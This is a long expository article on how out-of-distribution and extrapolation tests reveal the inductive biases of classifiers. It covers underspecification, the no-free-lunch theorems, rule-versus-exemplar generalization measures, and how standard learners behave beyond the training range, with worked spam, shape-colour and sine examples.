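# How extrapolation and out-of-distribution tests reveal the inductive biases of learned classifiers

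## Why equal test accuracy leaves the decision boundary open

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, labels each e-mail "junk" or "good". A learning algorithm, or learner, usually builds the classifier from training data, which consists of inputs and their correct labels. If each input is a point in a space with one axis per feature, the classifier divides that space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted label changes.

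The usual way to judge a classifier is to hold back some labelled examples during training and count how many it gets right. This is an in-distribution test, because the examples come at random from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different distribution, such as photographs from another hospital. An extrapolation test is an OOD test on inputs outside the training distribution's support, which is the set of inputs that distribution can produce. For instance, an input might combine features that never occur together in the training distribution.

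Two classifiers can have the same in-distribution accuracy but different decision boundaries, because an in-distribution test contains few or no inputs from the regions where the boundaries differ. If both also fit the training data equally well, which one a learner returns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one such hypothesis over another. This bias can come from the kinds of function the learner can express, the way inputs are encoded as numbers, or the training procedure. Researchers can't determine a large neural network's inductive bias just by reading its code, so they investigate it through experiments.

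### Four functions that fit two examples

Suppose a spam filter uses only two yes-or-no features, whether the message contains a link and whether the sender is unknown. In the training data, every junk message has both features and every good message has neither. The two features make four combinations, which can be labeled in 2⁴ = 16 ways. The training data fixes the labels of two combinations, so four of the 16 possible functions fit the data.

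| Link | Unknown sender | In training? | Link alone | Sender alone | Link AND unknown sender | Link OR unknown sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | good | good | good | good |
| yes | yes | yes | junk | junk | junk | junk |
| yes | no | no | junk | good | good | junk |
| no | yes | no | good | junk | good | junk |

An in-distribution test uses more messages from the same source, so it covers only the first two rows. All four functions score 100% on it, no matter how many messages it includes.

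A preference for simple boundaries doesn't settle the matter. If "no" is coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, the four combinations are the corners of a square, and a learner restricted to a single straight line can still produce any of the four surviving functions. A more specific learner gives each new message the label of the nearest training example. Its boundary runs along the diagonal through the two unseen corners, so it can't label either. But if "link" is coded as 2 instead of 1, a message with a link from a known sender lies at distance 1 from the junk example and distance 2 from the good one, so it counts as junk. A message without a link from an unknown sender lies closer to the good example, so it counts as good. The learner now follows the "link alone" function. Coding a link as 2 rather than 1 determines both labels that the data left open, even though that choice isn't a belief about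 spam.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this situation the name that has stuck. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors with about equally good in-distribution performance. They contrast it with a more familiar kind of failure, which they call structural, and which they illustrate with a network for diagnosing skin lesions. The network relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the image lacks, in which case the classifier with the best in-distribution score *has to* use it, and there is a real conflict between scoring well and behaving sensibly in a clinic where nobody has drawn any ink yet. The spam example contains no such conflict. A sensible function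 and a silly one tie for first place, and the pipeline returns one of them. (D'Amour and colleagues went on to demonstrate this in pipelines of production size, where changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, was enough to change OOD behaviour.)

### What equal accuracy does guarantee

Equal accuracy is not worthless as evidence about the boundary. If two classifiers give different labels to the same input, and the input has one correct label, at least one of the two is wrong. So every disagreement is an error of one classifier or the other, and the share of in-distribution inputs on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates:

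P(disagree) ≤ e₁ + e₂

Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of in-distribution inputs. With only two labels, they agree whenever both are wrong, so their disagreement rate is exactly e₁ + e₂ minus twice the probability that both err, where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of inputs, which is close to the maximum. If they make the same errors, they never disagree, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how much two classifiers differ.

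Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove an equivalent bound and give a small example that reaches it. They place 100 points on the corners of a square, 25 to a corner, with opposite corners sharing a label. No straight line can classify all the points correctly. The four best lines each misclassify a different corner, so each is 75% accurate, and any two disagree on 50% of the points, exactly the sum of their error rates. On real data, from a ProPublica dataset about COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave over 17% of people a different prediction.

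The bound on disagreement tightens as accuracy rises. Two classifiers that are each 99.9% accurate disagree on at most 0.2% of in-distribution inputs, so high accuracy tightly constrains the decision boundary across most of the training distribution. But the bound weights each region of input space by how often training inputs fall in it, and someone who deploys the classifier on a different distribution may need quite different weights.

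If two classifiers give opposite labels throughout a region that has probability 0.1% under the training distribution, and agree everywhere else, their accuracies differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 items will contain about ten from that region. For a classifier that is about 95% accurate, the standard error of an accuracy estimate from 10,000 items is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points, which is more than twice the largest difference the region can make.

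A better way to use the same test set is to run both classifiers on it and compare them only on the items where they differ, so that the errors they share cancel out. If one classifier is right on all ten of those items, the difference is clear, because under a sign test two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven with probability 2 in 1,024. If the true labels in the region are mixed and the split is seven to three, that probability is about a third, so the result is not unusual. Counting the disagreements does not require correct labels. But a paired comparison is limited to the items in the test set. If the region's probability were one in a million, 99 out of 100 test sets of this size would contain nothing from it.

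However large the test set, the expected number of test items outside the support of the data distribution is zero. Changing a classifier's predictions there in any way therefore leaves its in-distribution error unchanged.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, argued in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner with no bias, one that assumes nothing beyond the training data, could not generalize. Such a learner would consider every possible labelling of the inputs, discard those that contradict the training data, and label each new input by majority vote among the rest. For every remaining labelling that assigns "junk" to a new input, there is another that assigns "good" to it and is otherwise identical. Both fit the training data equally well, so the vote on every unseen input is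 a tie, however many examples the learner has seen. To do more than memorize, the learner needs some basis other than consistency with the data for preferring one remaining labelling to another.

David Wolpert proved a related theorem, one of the "no-free-lunch" results, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). It concerns only error on inputs outside the training set. To see how it works in the spam example, suppose the learner returns "link alone". If that is the true function, the learner gets both unseen combinations right. If the truth is AND or OR, it gets one of the two wrong, and if the truth is "sender alone", it gets both wrong. Its average error over the four possible truths is (0 + ½ + ½ + 1)/4 = ½, the same as flipping a coin. A learner that returned OR would have the same four error rates in a different order, and so the same average. Sterkenburg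 and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, work through a slightly larger example, in which the learner has tasted six of eight kinds of breakfast oatmeal and there are four possible truths about the other two.

Cross-validation, a standard practice, chooses the candidate learner with the lowest error on held-out data. Under the assumptions of Wolpert's theorem, it performs no better than "anti-cross-validation", the seemingly absurd method of choosing the learner with the highest error.

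All of this rests on averaging over the possible truths with equal weight, which is a very strong assumption. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that a uniform distribution describes a random universe, in which nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, and add that Wolpert should have to justify the assumption because he needs it to claim that all algorithms are equivalent. Wolpert had put the burden on anyone who claims a formal justification for a favourite algorithm. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things and denies that he is recommending it as a picture of the world. He argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution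 of problems it is actually used on. He also notes that knowing only that the real distribution isn't uniform doesn't help anyone choose an algorithm.

Both sides of the dispute over who owes whom a justification accept that any learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state this without any averaging. For example, the nearest-example learner with the stretched link axis is perfect if links make a message junk, but does very badly if unknown senders do. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard algorithms don't work from data alone. Someone must also choose a class of candidate functions, and that choice introduces much of the bias. So an experiment on "neural networks" is always an experiment on a particular network, with a particular input coding and training procedure, and changing any of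 these could change the result.

### Why smoothness helps only where there are data

Learning is possible when a learner can assume that the labels of different inputs are related, as real labels are. If nearby inputs tend to share a label, each training example provides information about the inputs around it, and with enough training examples, a new input from the same distribution will usually have some close by. Nearby examples are harder to find in high-dimensional spaces, but other regularities can also help, such as the label depending on only a few features or staying the same under certain changes to the input. The no-free-lunch argument does not apply under these assumptions, because it depends on the labels of unseen inputs being unrelated to the labels the learner has seen.

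An input far outside the support has no neighbours in the training set. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) describe regularity as local and extrapolation as global. They compare the sine function with a degree-nine polynomial that approximates it (its Taylor polynomial). Both curves are smooth and have short formulas, so a general preference for simplicity does not rule out either. Between −π and π, the typical gap between them is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the size of the sine. Between π and 3π, the typical gap is about 230, roughly 100,000 times larger.

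Each of these curves becomes a classifier if we label an input "positive" wherever the curve lies above zero. Between −π and π, the two classifiers agree on every input where the sine isn't exactly zero, so even unlimited noiseless training labels from that range could not distinguish them. They disagree from about 5 to 2π, because the polynomial has climbed back above zero while the sine is still below it. Past 3π, the sine keeps changing sign, but the polynomial never does again.

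Some assumptions do reach beyond the data. Anyone who assumes that the pattern repeats will choose the sine and get every later label right, if it does repeat. But that is an assumption about this particular pattern, much stronger than smoothness, and the labels between −π and π cannot support it against the polynomial. Aguilar and colleagues observe that the two obstacles respond to opposite remedies. Assuming regularity removes the no-free-lunch problem and leaves the extrapolation problem where it was; a strip of data from just past the edge of the training range can resolve the extrapolation problem and does nothing about no free lunch. (They also derive a limit on how reliably any procedure can tell two such curves apart from noisy data inside the range.)

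### How a designed test exposes a bias

A small set of inputs chosen because the candidate functions disagree on them is more useful than a larger in-distribution test set. The experimenter writes down candidate functions that fit the training data equally well, finds inputs that they label differently, and checks which function matches the trained classifier's outputs on those inputs. D'Amour and colleagues use the broader term "stress test" for any evaluation that observes a predictor's outputs on specifically designed inputs.

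Two inputs are enough to identify which of the four rules the spam filter learned, whereas ten million in-distribution messages could not. The first is a message from a known sender that contains a link. If the filter labels it junk, the rule is either "link alone" or OR; if it labels it good, the rule is either "sender alone" or AND. The second, a message from an unknown sender without a link, distinguishes between the two remaining rules.

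The experiment reveals a preference between the rivals only if they predict the training labels equally well, or very nearly. If the link predicts junk perfectly and the unknown sender predicts it 98% of the time, a filter may follow the link just because it fits the data better. The test inputs should also differ from the training inputs in the missing combination and as little else as possible, since a classifier may respond to any other difference. Matched pairs help with this. D'Amour and colleagues describe "contrastive" evaluations, in which the experimenter modifies one input in a controlled way and checks whether the output changes. Finally, one trained classifier is only one draw from what the learner might have returned, so to draw conclusions about the learner, the experimenter has to train it repeatedly with different random seeds and report how often the classifier follows each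 rival.

The word "error" needs care here, because the training data in the spam example do not single out any of the four functions as correct. A filter that labels a linkless message from a stranger as junk may be doing what its owner wanted or what its owner feared, but either way the label is consistent with the training data. Many OOD benchmarks fix a correct answer in advance and report accuracy, which is reasonable for testing whether a system is fit for some use. As a measurement of inductive bias, a score of 30% mainly indicates that the learner prefers some other function, which further tests would need to identify.

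The hardest limit is that a designed test separates only the hypotheses its designer thought of. Suppose we add a third yes-or-no feature to the spam example, whether the message is in English, and all the training messages and both test messages were in English. There are now eight possible inputs, and the experimenter knows the filter's answer to four of them. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 functions that match everything observed, and the experimenter would record all of them as "link alone". One of them labels every non-English message as junk. An experimenter who suspects this can add a French message to the test. Otherwise, the experimenter will report that the filter follows the link, which is known to be true only for English messages.

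## Shape, colour and a missing combination: rule or similarity

In the spam example, the link and the unknown sender always appeared together in training, so a message with only one of them showed which feature the filter followed. *Distinguishing rule and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) presents a general protocol that uses such missing combinations to measure two biases separately. Feature-level bias is a learner's preference for one feature over another when both predict the label. The other bias is a learner's tendency, when one feature is enough, either to use the fewest features that suffice (rule-based) or to label a new input by its overall similarity to training examples (exemplar-based).

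### Three training sets and one red square

The paper's example uses objects that vary in shape and colour and have the invented names "dax" and "fep". Suppose round objects are daxes and square objects are feps, and either kind can be red or blue. Shape is then the discriminant, the feature that defines the label, and colour is the distractor. The test object is always a red square, while the training set varies but never includes one.

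| Training condition | Training objects | Red square, rule-based | Red square, exemplar-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | red round daxes, blue square feps | fep if the rule uses shape, dax if it uses colour | tie |
| Zero shot | blue round daxes, blue square feps | fep | fep |
| Partial exposure | red round daxes, blue round daxes, blue square feps | fep | tie |

Cue conflict repeats the situation of the spam filter, so the label that a learner gives the red square shows which feature it favours.

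In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a red object. The red square is a fep under the shape rule. Similarity gives the same answer, because the red square has the same shape as the blue squares and nothing in common with the blue round objects. Success here means that the learner has learned to use shape and can apply it to an object of a new colour.

Partial exposure adds red round daxes. A learner that already sorts blue objects by shape can label these correctly without changing its rule. But the red square now shares its colour with the new daxes and its shape with the feps. A learner that goes by shape still calls it a fep, while one that gives every feature equal weight has no reason to prefer either label.

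In principle, more training data should make this problem easier. The zero-shot condition leaves four possible functions, as in the spam example, while partial exposure leaves only two, "feps are square" and "feps are square and blue". A learner that does worse under partial exposure than under zero shot does so even though the extra evidence ruled out only wrong functions.

### Where the distinction comes from

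Psychologists were debating rules and similarity decades before anyone studied the question in neural networks. In 1963, Shepard and Chang asked how far generalization between similar stimuli could explain how people learn to classify. Robert Nosofsky's exemplar model, from the 1980s, scores each category by adding up a new object's similarity to every remembered member. In 1991, Allen and Brooks found that similarity affects even people who know a rule. After being taught a reliable rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals, people still made more errors on new animals that closely resembled a training animal from the other category.

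Nosofsky's model also shows that the "tie" in the table is an idealization. Under partial exposure, half the training objects are blue squares, which keeps daxes and feps equally common. If two objects that share one feature have a similarity of s, and two that share neither have a similarity of s², the total similarity is 0.5s for "fep" and 0.25s + 0.25s² for "dax". If the model chooses each label in proportion to its total, the probability of "fep" is 2/(3 + s). This lies between one half and two thirds, so a pure exemplar learner can do somewhat better than chance.

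*Mechanisms underlying speech sound discrimination and categorization in humans and zebra finches* compares people and birds on a similar task, in which neither of two sound features predicts the category by itself. The birds got 86% of the trained sounds right but only about 55% of new ones, which suggests that they had largely memorized the examples. People did about as well on new sounds as on trained ones. Dasgupta and colleagues didn't test people, so any comparison between their networks and human learners depends on studies like these.

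### The two measures

The formal version replaces shape and colour with two yes-or-no features, z_disc for the discriminant and z_dist for the distractor. Their four combinations are the quadrants of the input space. Both classes are equally common in training, and two probabilities describe how often the distractor is present in each:

π₀ = P(z_dist = 1 | z_disc = 0)
π₁ = P(z_dist = 1 | z_disc = 1)

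For the red squares, π₀ is the share of daxes that are red and π₁ the share of feps that are red. Cue conflict has π₀ = 1 and π₁ = 0, zero shot has both at 0, and partial exposure has π₀ = 0.5 and π₁ = 0. The held-out quadrant is the one where both features equal 1, and accuracy there means the share of inputs that the classifier labels according to the discriminant. Two subtractions then give the measures:

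FLB = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5
EvR = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure

Feature-level bias (FLB) is positive if the learner favours the discriminant and negative if it favours the distractor. Exemplar-versus-rule propensity (EvR) is the zero-shot score minus the partial-exposure score. It is 0 for a purely rule-based learner and 0.5 for one that is perfect in the zero-shot condition but splits evenly after partial exposure. The subtraction matters because a classifier might fail on red squares merely because shape is hard to learn or red is unfamiliar, and both problems also lower the zero-shot score.

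### Points in a plane

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the measures on learners whose biases they could set by hand. Each training set had 75 points in a plane, with the sign of the horizontal coordinate as the discriminant and the sign of the vertical coordinate as the distractor.

The first experiments used generalized linear models, which compute a weighted sum of the features and turn it into a probability. A model with only the two original features can't represent an effect of "square and blue" beyond the separate effects of shape and colour, so the experiments added a third feature, the product of the two. Without any penalty on the weights, this model had a clearly positive EvR. An L2 penalty, based on the squares of the weights, reduced the EvR, and an L1 penalty, based on their absolute values, brought it to zero.

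A stripped-down version with one point per combination shows why the penalties differ. Code square as +1 and round as −1, red as +1 and blue as −1, and require a score of +1 for feps and −1 for daxes. Two of the solutions that fit all three training combinations exactly are:

| Weights | Shape | Colour | Product | Intercept | L1 cost | L2 cost | Score for red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
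| Shape only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 (fep) |
| Spread out | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 (dax) |

With no charge for the intercept, the L1 penalty favours the shape rule and the L2 penalty favours the spread-out solution, which calls the red square a dax. The two penalties look like minor variants of one another, and the training data can't distinguish their results. (On the real, continuous data the L2 penalty was milder than this, since it lowered the EvR compared with no penalty at all.)

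As a second check, Dasgupta and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which predict the label of a new point mainly from nearby training points. A setting called the lengthscale determines how far "nearby" extends. EvR was lowest at long lengthscales and rose as they shortened the lengthscale.

The four-point version of this case has a neat solution too. Let q be the similarity of two objects that differ in one feature, so that with the standard kernel (the function that turns distance into similarity) two objects that differ in both have similarity q². A long lengthscale puts q near 1 and a short one puts it near 0. After zero-shot training, the model's score for the red square is q times the score of the blue square, which is q. After partial exposure it is

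q × (+1) + q × (−1) − q² × (−1) = q²

where the terms come from the blue square, the red round object and the blue round object. At q = 0.9, partial exposure lowers the score only from 0.90 to 0.81. At q = 0.2, it lowers it from 0.20 to 0.04. The score stays positive, so with four exact points the model would call the red square a fep at every lengthscale. When the points are scattered, though, a few badly placed training examples can reverse a score of 0.04.

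Widening a small neural network with one hidden layer raised its EvR. A deeper network with the same number of units had about the same EvR as the wide one, even though depth usually lets a network represent more complicated functions. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that a network needs spare capacity to generalize by exemplars, but that capacity alone doesn't explain how much it relies on them.

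### Film reviews

The first test on real data used reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). The discriminant was whether a review was positive or negative. As the distractor, Dasgupta and colleagues needed a word that appears in about half the reviews, equally often in positive and negative ones, and they chose "film". They trained a small recurrent network, an LSTM with 20 hidden units, on about 21,000 reviews.

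In the cue-conflict condition, the network labelled only 19.7% of the held-out reviews by their sentiment, which gives an FLB of −0.3. It learned the common word "film" much more easily than sentiment. In the zero-shot condition it labelled 84% correctly, so seeing "film" for the first time at test did little harm. In the partial-exposure condition it labelled 30.1% correctly, and the difference between these two accuracies gives an EvR of 0.54.

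That last number is too large for the simplest exemplar account. A learner that scored 84% in the zero-shot condition and then split its answers evenly would have an EvR of 0.34. To produce the other 0.20, the network must have given the word "film" more weight than sentiment, as the cue-conflict result would lead us to expect. It did not rely on the word alone, or its accuracy would have stayed at the cue-conflict level. With only one pair of features, however, we cannot tell how large the EvR would have been if both had been equally easy.

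### Faces, and a gain from throwing data away

Dasgupta and colleagues varied the features using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes per image. They used six pairs of attributes and trained residual networks, a standard design for image classification, at three depths and six widths, with 30 random seeds for each.

Feature-level bias (FLB) varied widely. The networks learned "male" much more easily than "high cheekbones", for example, but learned "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick" about equally easily. EvR was not clearly negative for any pair, and it varied with FLB, so Dasgupta and colleagues fitted a line relating the two. The line predicts a positive EvR where FLB is zero, so partial exposure hurt performance even when neither feature was easier to learn. Six pairs are few points for a regression, but this is better evidence for an exemplar bias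 than the reviews provide. Network size made no consistent difference, unlike in the plane.

The practical demonstration used photographs from CelebA, where blond men are rare. With blond men missing from the training set, adding correctly labelled photographs of another combination of sex and hair colour made networks worse at classifying them. A network trained to recognize men got 75.1% of blond men right when its training images showed only people who weren't blond, but 60.2% when blond women were added. A network trained to recognize blond hair got 68.2% of blond men right after seeing only women in training, but 49.8% when the training set also included men who weren't blond.

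A common training split of CelebA comes close to this situation without having been designed to. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that it contains 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men and 22,880 blond women, but only 1,387 blond men. For a classifier that predicts blond hair, with sex as the distractor, these counts give π₀ = 0.48 and π₁ = 0.06, near the 0.5 and 0 of partial exposure.

The accuracies above are for blond men only, but someone deploying the network will care about everyone else as well. A network trained without blond women could easily do worse on them. The drawback of discarding data is easier to see in a related method that, unlike removing a quadrant, keeps all four groups but cuts each to the size of the smallest. Waterbirds is a benchmark of water and land birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and its smallest training group has 56 images out of 4,795. *Distributionally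 Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that this kind of subsampling raised accuracy on the worst group from 70.7% to 88.1% but lowered average accuracy on the original mix of groups from 98.1% to 92.0%.

### Does EvR only measure sensitivity to correlation?

Under partial exposure, every red object is a dax, so colour correlates with the label, whereas in the zero-shot condition colour never varies. A sceptic could say that EvR is just a new name for a familiar weakness, which is that classifiers tend to use features that happen to correlate with the label in training.

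With equally common classes, the size of the correlation between discriminant and distractor is

|ρ| = |π₀ − π₁| / √((π₀ + π₁)(2 − π₀ − π₁))

For partial exposure this gives 0.5/√(0.5 × 1.5) = 0.58. As a control, Dasgupta and colleagues tested other values of π₀ and π₁ that produce the same correlation. On CelebA, with π₀ = 0.825 and π₁ = 0.25, the drop from the zero-shot score nearly vanished. They conclude that the EvR measures something other than sensitivity to correlation.

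When π₁ is raised from zero to 0.25, one training image in eight shows the combination being tested. The CelebA training sets had roughly 4,000 to 40,000 images, so the network saw about 500 to 5,000 examples of it. Explaining why those examples help doesn't require a theory of rules and exemplars.

Choosing a different π₀ can't fix this. If π₁ = 0, the formula reduces to |ρ| = √(π₀/(2 − π₀)), which rises steadily with π₀ and equals 0.58 only at π₀ = 0.5, the partial exposure condition. If the correlation runs the other way, π₁ is larger than π₀ and so can't be zero. Every other condition with the same strength of correlation therefore includes some examples of the tested combination in training, so it no longer tests extrapolation.

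The control shows only that the correlation doesn't by itself determine accuracy on the held-out quadrant, since accuracy changed while the correlation stayed fixed. It was meant to show that a learner with no exemplar bias, only a tendency to rely on correlated features, would have a low EvR. It doesn't show this, because such a learner would also recover after seeing hundreds of counterexamples.

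The smallest step in the two-dimensional experiment, with π₁ = 0.01, comes closest to a clean control, since a training set of 75 points contains on average 0.4 points from the tested quadrant. At the next step, with π₁ = 0.1, it contains about four. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a drastic fall in the effective EvR across the sequence as a whole. An alternative is to let the classes differ in frequency. If feps make up a quarter of the training set and two thirds of the daxes are red, the correlation is again 0.58 with no red squares. But this replaces one confound with another, because a learner may favour "dax" simply because daxes are more common.

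Two further arguments in the paper deserve less weight than the control. The first is that different ways of weakening a correlation affect extrapolation differently. The main text reports more rule-based behaviour when π₁ goes up than when π₀ comes down, but the appendix on the two-dimensional data reports the opposite, and the CelebA runs don't clearly favour either. The second is that earlier work found larger networks more sensitive to spurious correlations, whereas the EvR on CelebA didn't grow with network size. This difference is real, but the EvR did grow with network width on the two-dimensional data.

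Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, give a reason to doubt that the two explanations are rivals in the first place. They analyse kernel models, which generalize through the similarity between inputs, and solve the partial-exposure problem exactly. Let S be the similarity of two objects with one feature in common, on a scale where identical objects have similarity 1 and objects with nothing in common have similarity 0. S can go up to 0.5, where the model represents shape and colour separately and has no extra representation of their combination. The margin on the red square, meaning the score in favour of the correct label when the training objects all have margin 1, is

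zero shot: S/(1 − S)
partial exposure: 2S²/(1 − 2S²)

At S = 0.5, both margins are 1. At S = 0.4 they are 0.67 and 0.47, and at S = 0.25 they are 0.33 and 0.14. The margin always falls further with partial exposure, as Dasgupta and colleagues found. But Lippl and Stachenfeld describe the extra drop as a shortcut. Colour alone correctly classifies two of the three training combinations, the model can memorize the third, and a solution that relies partly on colour has smaller weights. In their models, similarity to the training examples and sensitivity to the correlation describe the same calculation.

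They also trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on a harder task with missing combinations, in which a context cue determines which of two other features gives the label. When the context alone predicted two thirds of the training labels, the networks did worse than chance on the missing combinations. They did better than chance when fewer combinations were missing and the context predicted the labels less well. These results agree only qualitatively with the kernel theory, since the networks' internal similarities changed a great deal during training.

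### Rule-like behaviour and its causes

Later experiments don't support the claim that all neural networks generalize by exemplars. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on partial exposure with two features of equal size and difficulty. The networks always labelled the held-out combination by the rule, but the same architecture gave exemplar-based answers when the examples were in its prompt. The researchers showed the counterpart of the blue squares twice as often as the other objects to balance the classes, and they found the same pattern without the doubling.

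A model can score perfectly on the missing combination and still rely partly on the distractor. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's formula, the partial-exposure margin is positive for every S above zero. A kernel model with tightly clustered inputs would therefore classify every red square correctly, and have an EvR of zero, even though colour shifted its scores toward the wrong label. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each input falls, so measuring how much the distractor contributes also requires looking at the scores.

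A 2026 dispute over how language models learn verbs again raised the question of whether such behaviour can identify a mechanism at all. Jian and Manning had tracked GPT-2, a small language model, during training. For some verbs, the model's predictions began to distinguish classes, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, before they distinguished individual verbs within a class. Jian and Manning took this as a sign that the model learns abstractions first. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) ran the same analysis on simulated learners that can't form abstractions, because each one estimates a verb's behaviour only from that verb's own examples.

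The outcome depended on how strongly each learner reacted to single observations. The most reactive learners showed differences between individual verbs first in about 99% of runs. The least reactive, an idealized learner unaffected by any single observation, showed differences between classes first in 85% of runs. The criterion for class differences only compares distances with each other, whereas the criterion for individual verbs requires distances to pass a fixed size. A less reactive learner keeps all its distances small for a long time, so it meets the relative criterion early and the absolute one late. It therefore appears to learn abstractions, although it has none.

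Their result doesn't carry over directly, because it concerns the order of learning and partial exposure tests the end state. But a similar worry applies here, because an exemplar model that stores every training object and has no explicit rule can behave almost exactly as if it had one. Suppose the model gives more weight to shape than to colour, so that a mismatch in colour multiplies similarity by 0.8 and a mismatch in shape multiplies it by 0.05. With the class balance used above, Nosofsky's summing procedure makes the model call the red square a fep 95% of the time.

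Measuring feature-level bias would detect this if the weights were fixed, because the model would also favour shape after cue conflict. It would miss a model that learns its weights from the training data. Nothing in the cue conflict data would lead such a model to favour shape, but partial exposure would, because shape predicts all the labels and colour doesn't. Conversely, a learner that searches for explicit rules and settles on "feps are square and blue" will have a high EvR without comparing anything to stored examples.

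Researchers studying human learners met the same difficulty. *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* compares RULEX, a model that learns rules and their exceptions, with ALCOVE, a neural network built on stored exemplars. Both predicted people's average answers on new items extremely well. They differed on the patterns of individual people's answers, and each had trouble with some of those patterns. Experiments on networks should therefore keep the runs separate. An average of 50% after partial exposure could mean that every network splits the red squares evenly, or that half the networks learned "square" and the other half learned "square and blue". Only the first of these fits the exemplar account.

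Further tests can narrow the possible explanations. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes small language models that recalled their training examples perfectly. Swapping features between the examples revealed that the models were matching sentence templates to features, with no general knowledge that shape defines a category. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that a two-layer transformer filled in a missing entry that interpolation from similar examples can't recover, and that an analysis of its weights found the exact logical operation responsible. This is much stronger evidence of a rule than accuracy on a held-out quadrant, though so far it comes from networks small enough to analyse in this detail.

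## Inputs beyond the range of the training data

The red square was a new combination of features. An input can also be new because a single feature has a value outside the range of the training data. With one numerical feature, every input is a point on a line, and we can work out by hand what most standard learners will predict outside that range.

Suppose the true label of a number x is the sign of sin(x), and the training data lie between −π and π. In that range the sine is positive exactly when x is, so the rule "x is positive" fits the data as well as the true rule does. The two rules disagree just beyond π. At x = 10, for example, the sine is −0.54, so the true label is negative, but the rule "x is positive" gives a positive label.

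### Six predictions at x = 10

| Learner | What decides the label above π | x = 7 (truth: positive) | x = 10 (truth: negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | a single cut-off, near 0 | positive | positive |
| Nearest neighbour | the training example closest to π | positive | positive |
| Decision tree | the outermost leaf | positive | positive |
| ReLU network | a straight line, continued | positive (99.9%) | positive (99.995%) |
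| Gaussian process, RBF kernel | a default of 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Any of these, given only sin(x) | the value of the sine | positive | negative |

A threshold classifier, a nearest-neighbour learner and a decision tree all extend the label at the edge of the data to inputs beyond it. The tree splits the range until each piece, or leaf, contains a single label. Here one split near 0 is enough, and the right-hand leaf has no upper limit. A deeper tree would do much the same, because its rightmost leaf would also have no upper limit.

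A ReLU network consists of units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so its score is a chain of straight segments with finitely many kinks. Beyond the last kink, the score follows one straight line, which can cross zero at most once, while the true label changes at every multiple of π. Fitting the training data does not require the score to fall as x approaches π, so the line will usually slope upwards. One of the simplest networks that fits, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), has the score x. The usual conversion to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), gives "positive" a probability of 96% at π and 99.995% at 10, so the classifier is more confident beyond π than on any training example.

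For a Gaussian process with the standard RBF kernel, the similarity of two inputs at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the lengthscale. The number 10 is 6.86 above π, so with ℓ = 1 its similarity to the nearest training example is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. The training examples therefore have practically no influence there, and the model returns to its default prediction. With a longer lengthscale, the model would keep predicting "positive" further from the training data.

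A learner whose only feature is sin(x) receives −0.54 in place of 10, and −0.54 is well inside the range that the training data covered. All five methods now get 10 right, and every other number too. But that success belongs to whoever chose the feature. If the true rule had been "x is positive", the same choice would have made all five wrong at 10. (The column for x = 7 shows how easily a badly placed test misses all this.)

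Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, compared eight kinds of classifier on simulated data. They retrained each kind on 64 new training sets and mapped how much its predictions varied. For nearest neighbours and trees, the variation stayed in a narrow band along the decision boundary, even where there were no data. For the neural network, it grew along the boundary with distance from the data. For the Gaussian process, it was confined to the area near the data. The low variation farther away is probably not evidence of reliable predictions, because a model that returns to the same default on every run shows no variation.

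### A sine and its polynomial imitation

Aguilar and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on trained models. The task was regression, so the models predicted the value of the sine rather than its sign. They were trained on noise-free data with inputs between −π and π, and tested on inputs between π and 3π. Error is reported as the mean absolute error divided by the target's mean absolute value, as a percentage, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100%.

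| Model | Input | Error in range | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Neural network | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |

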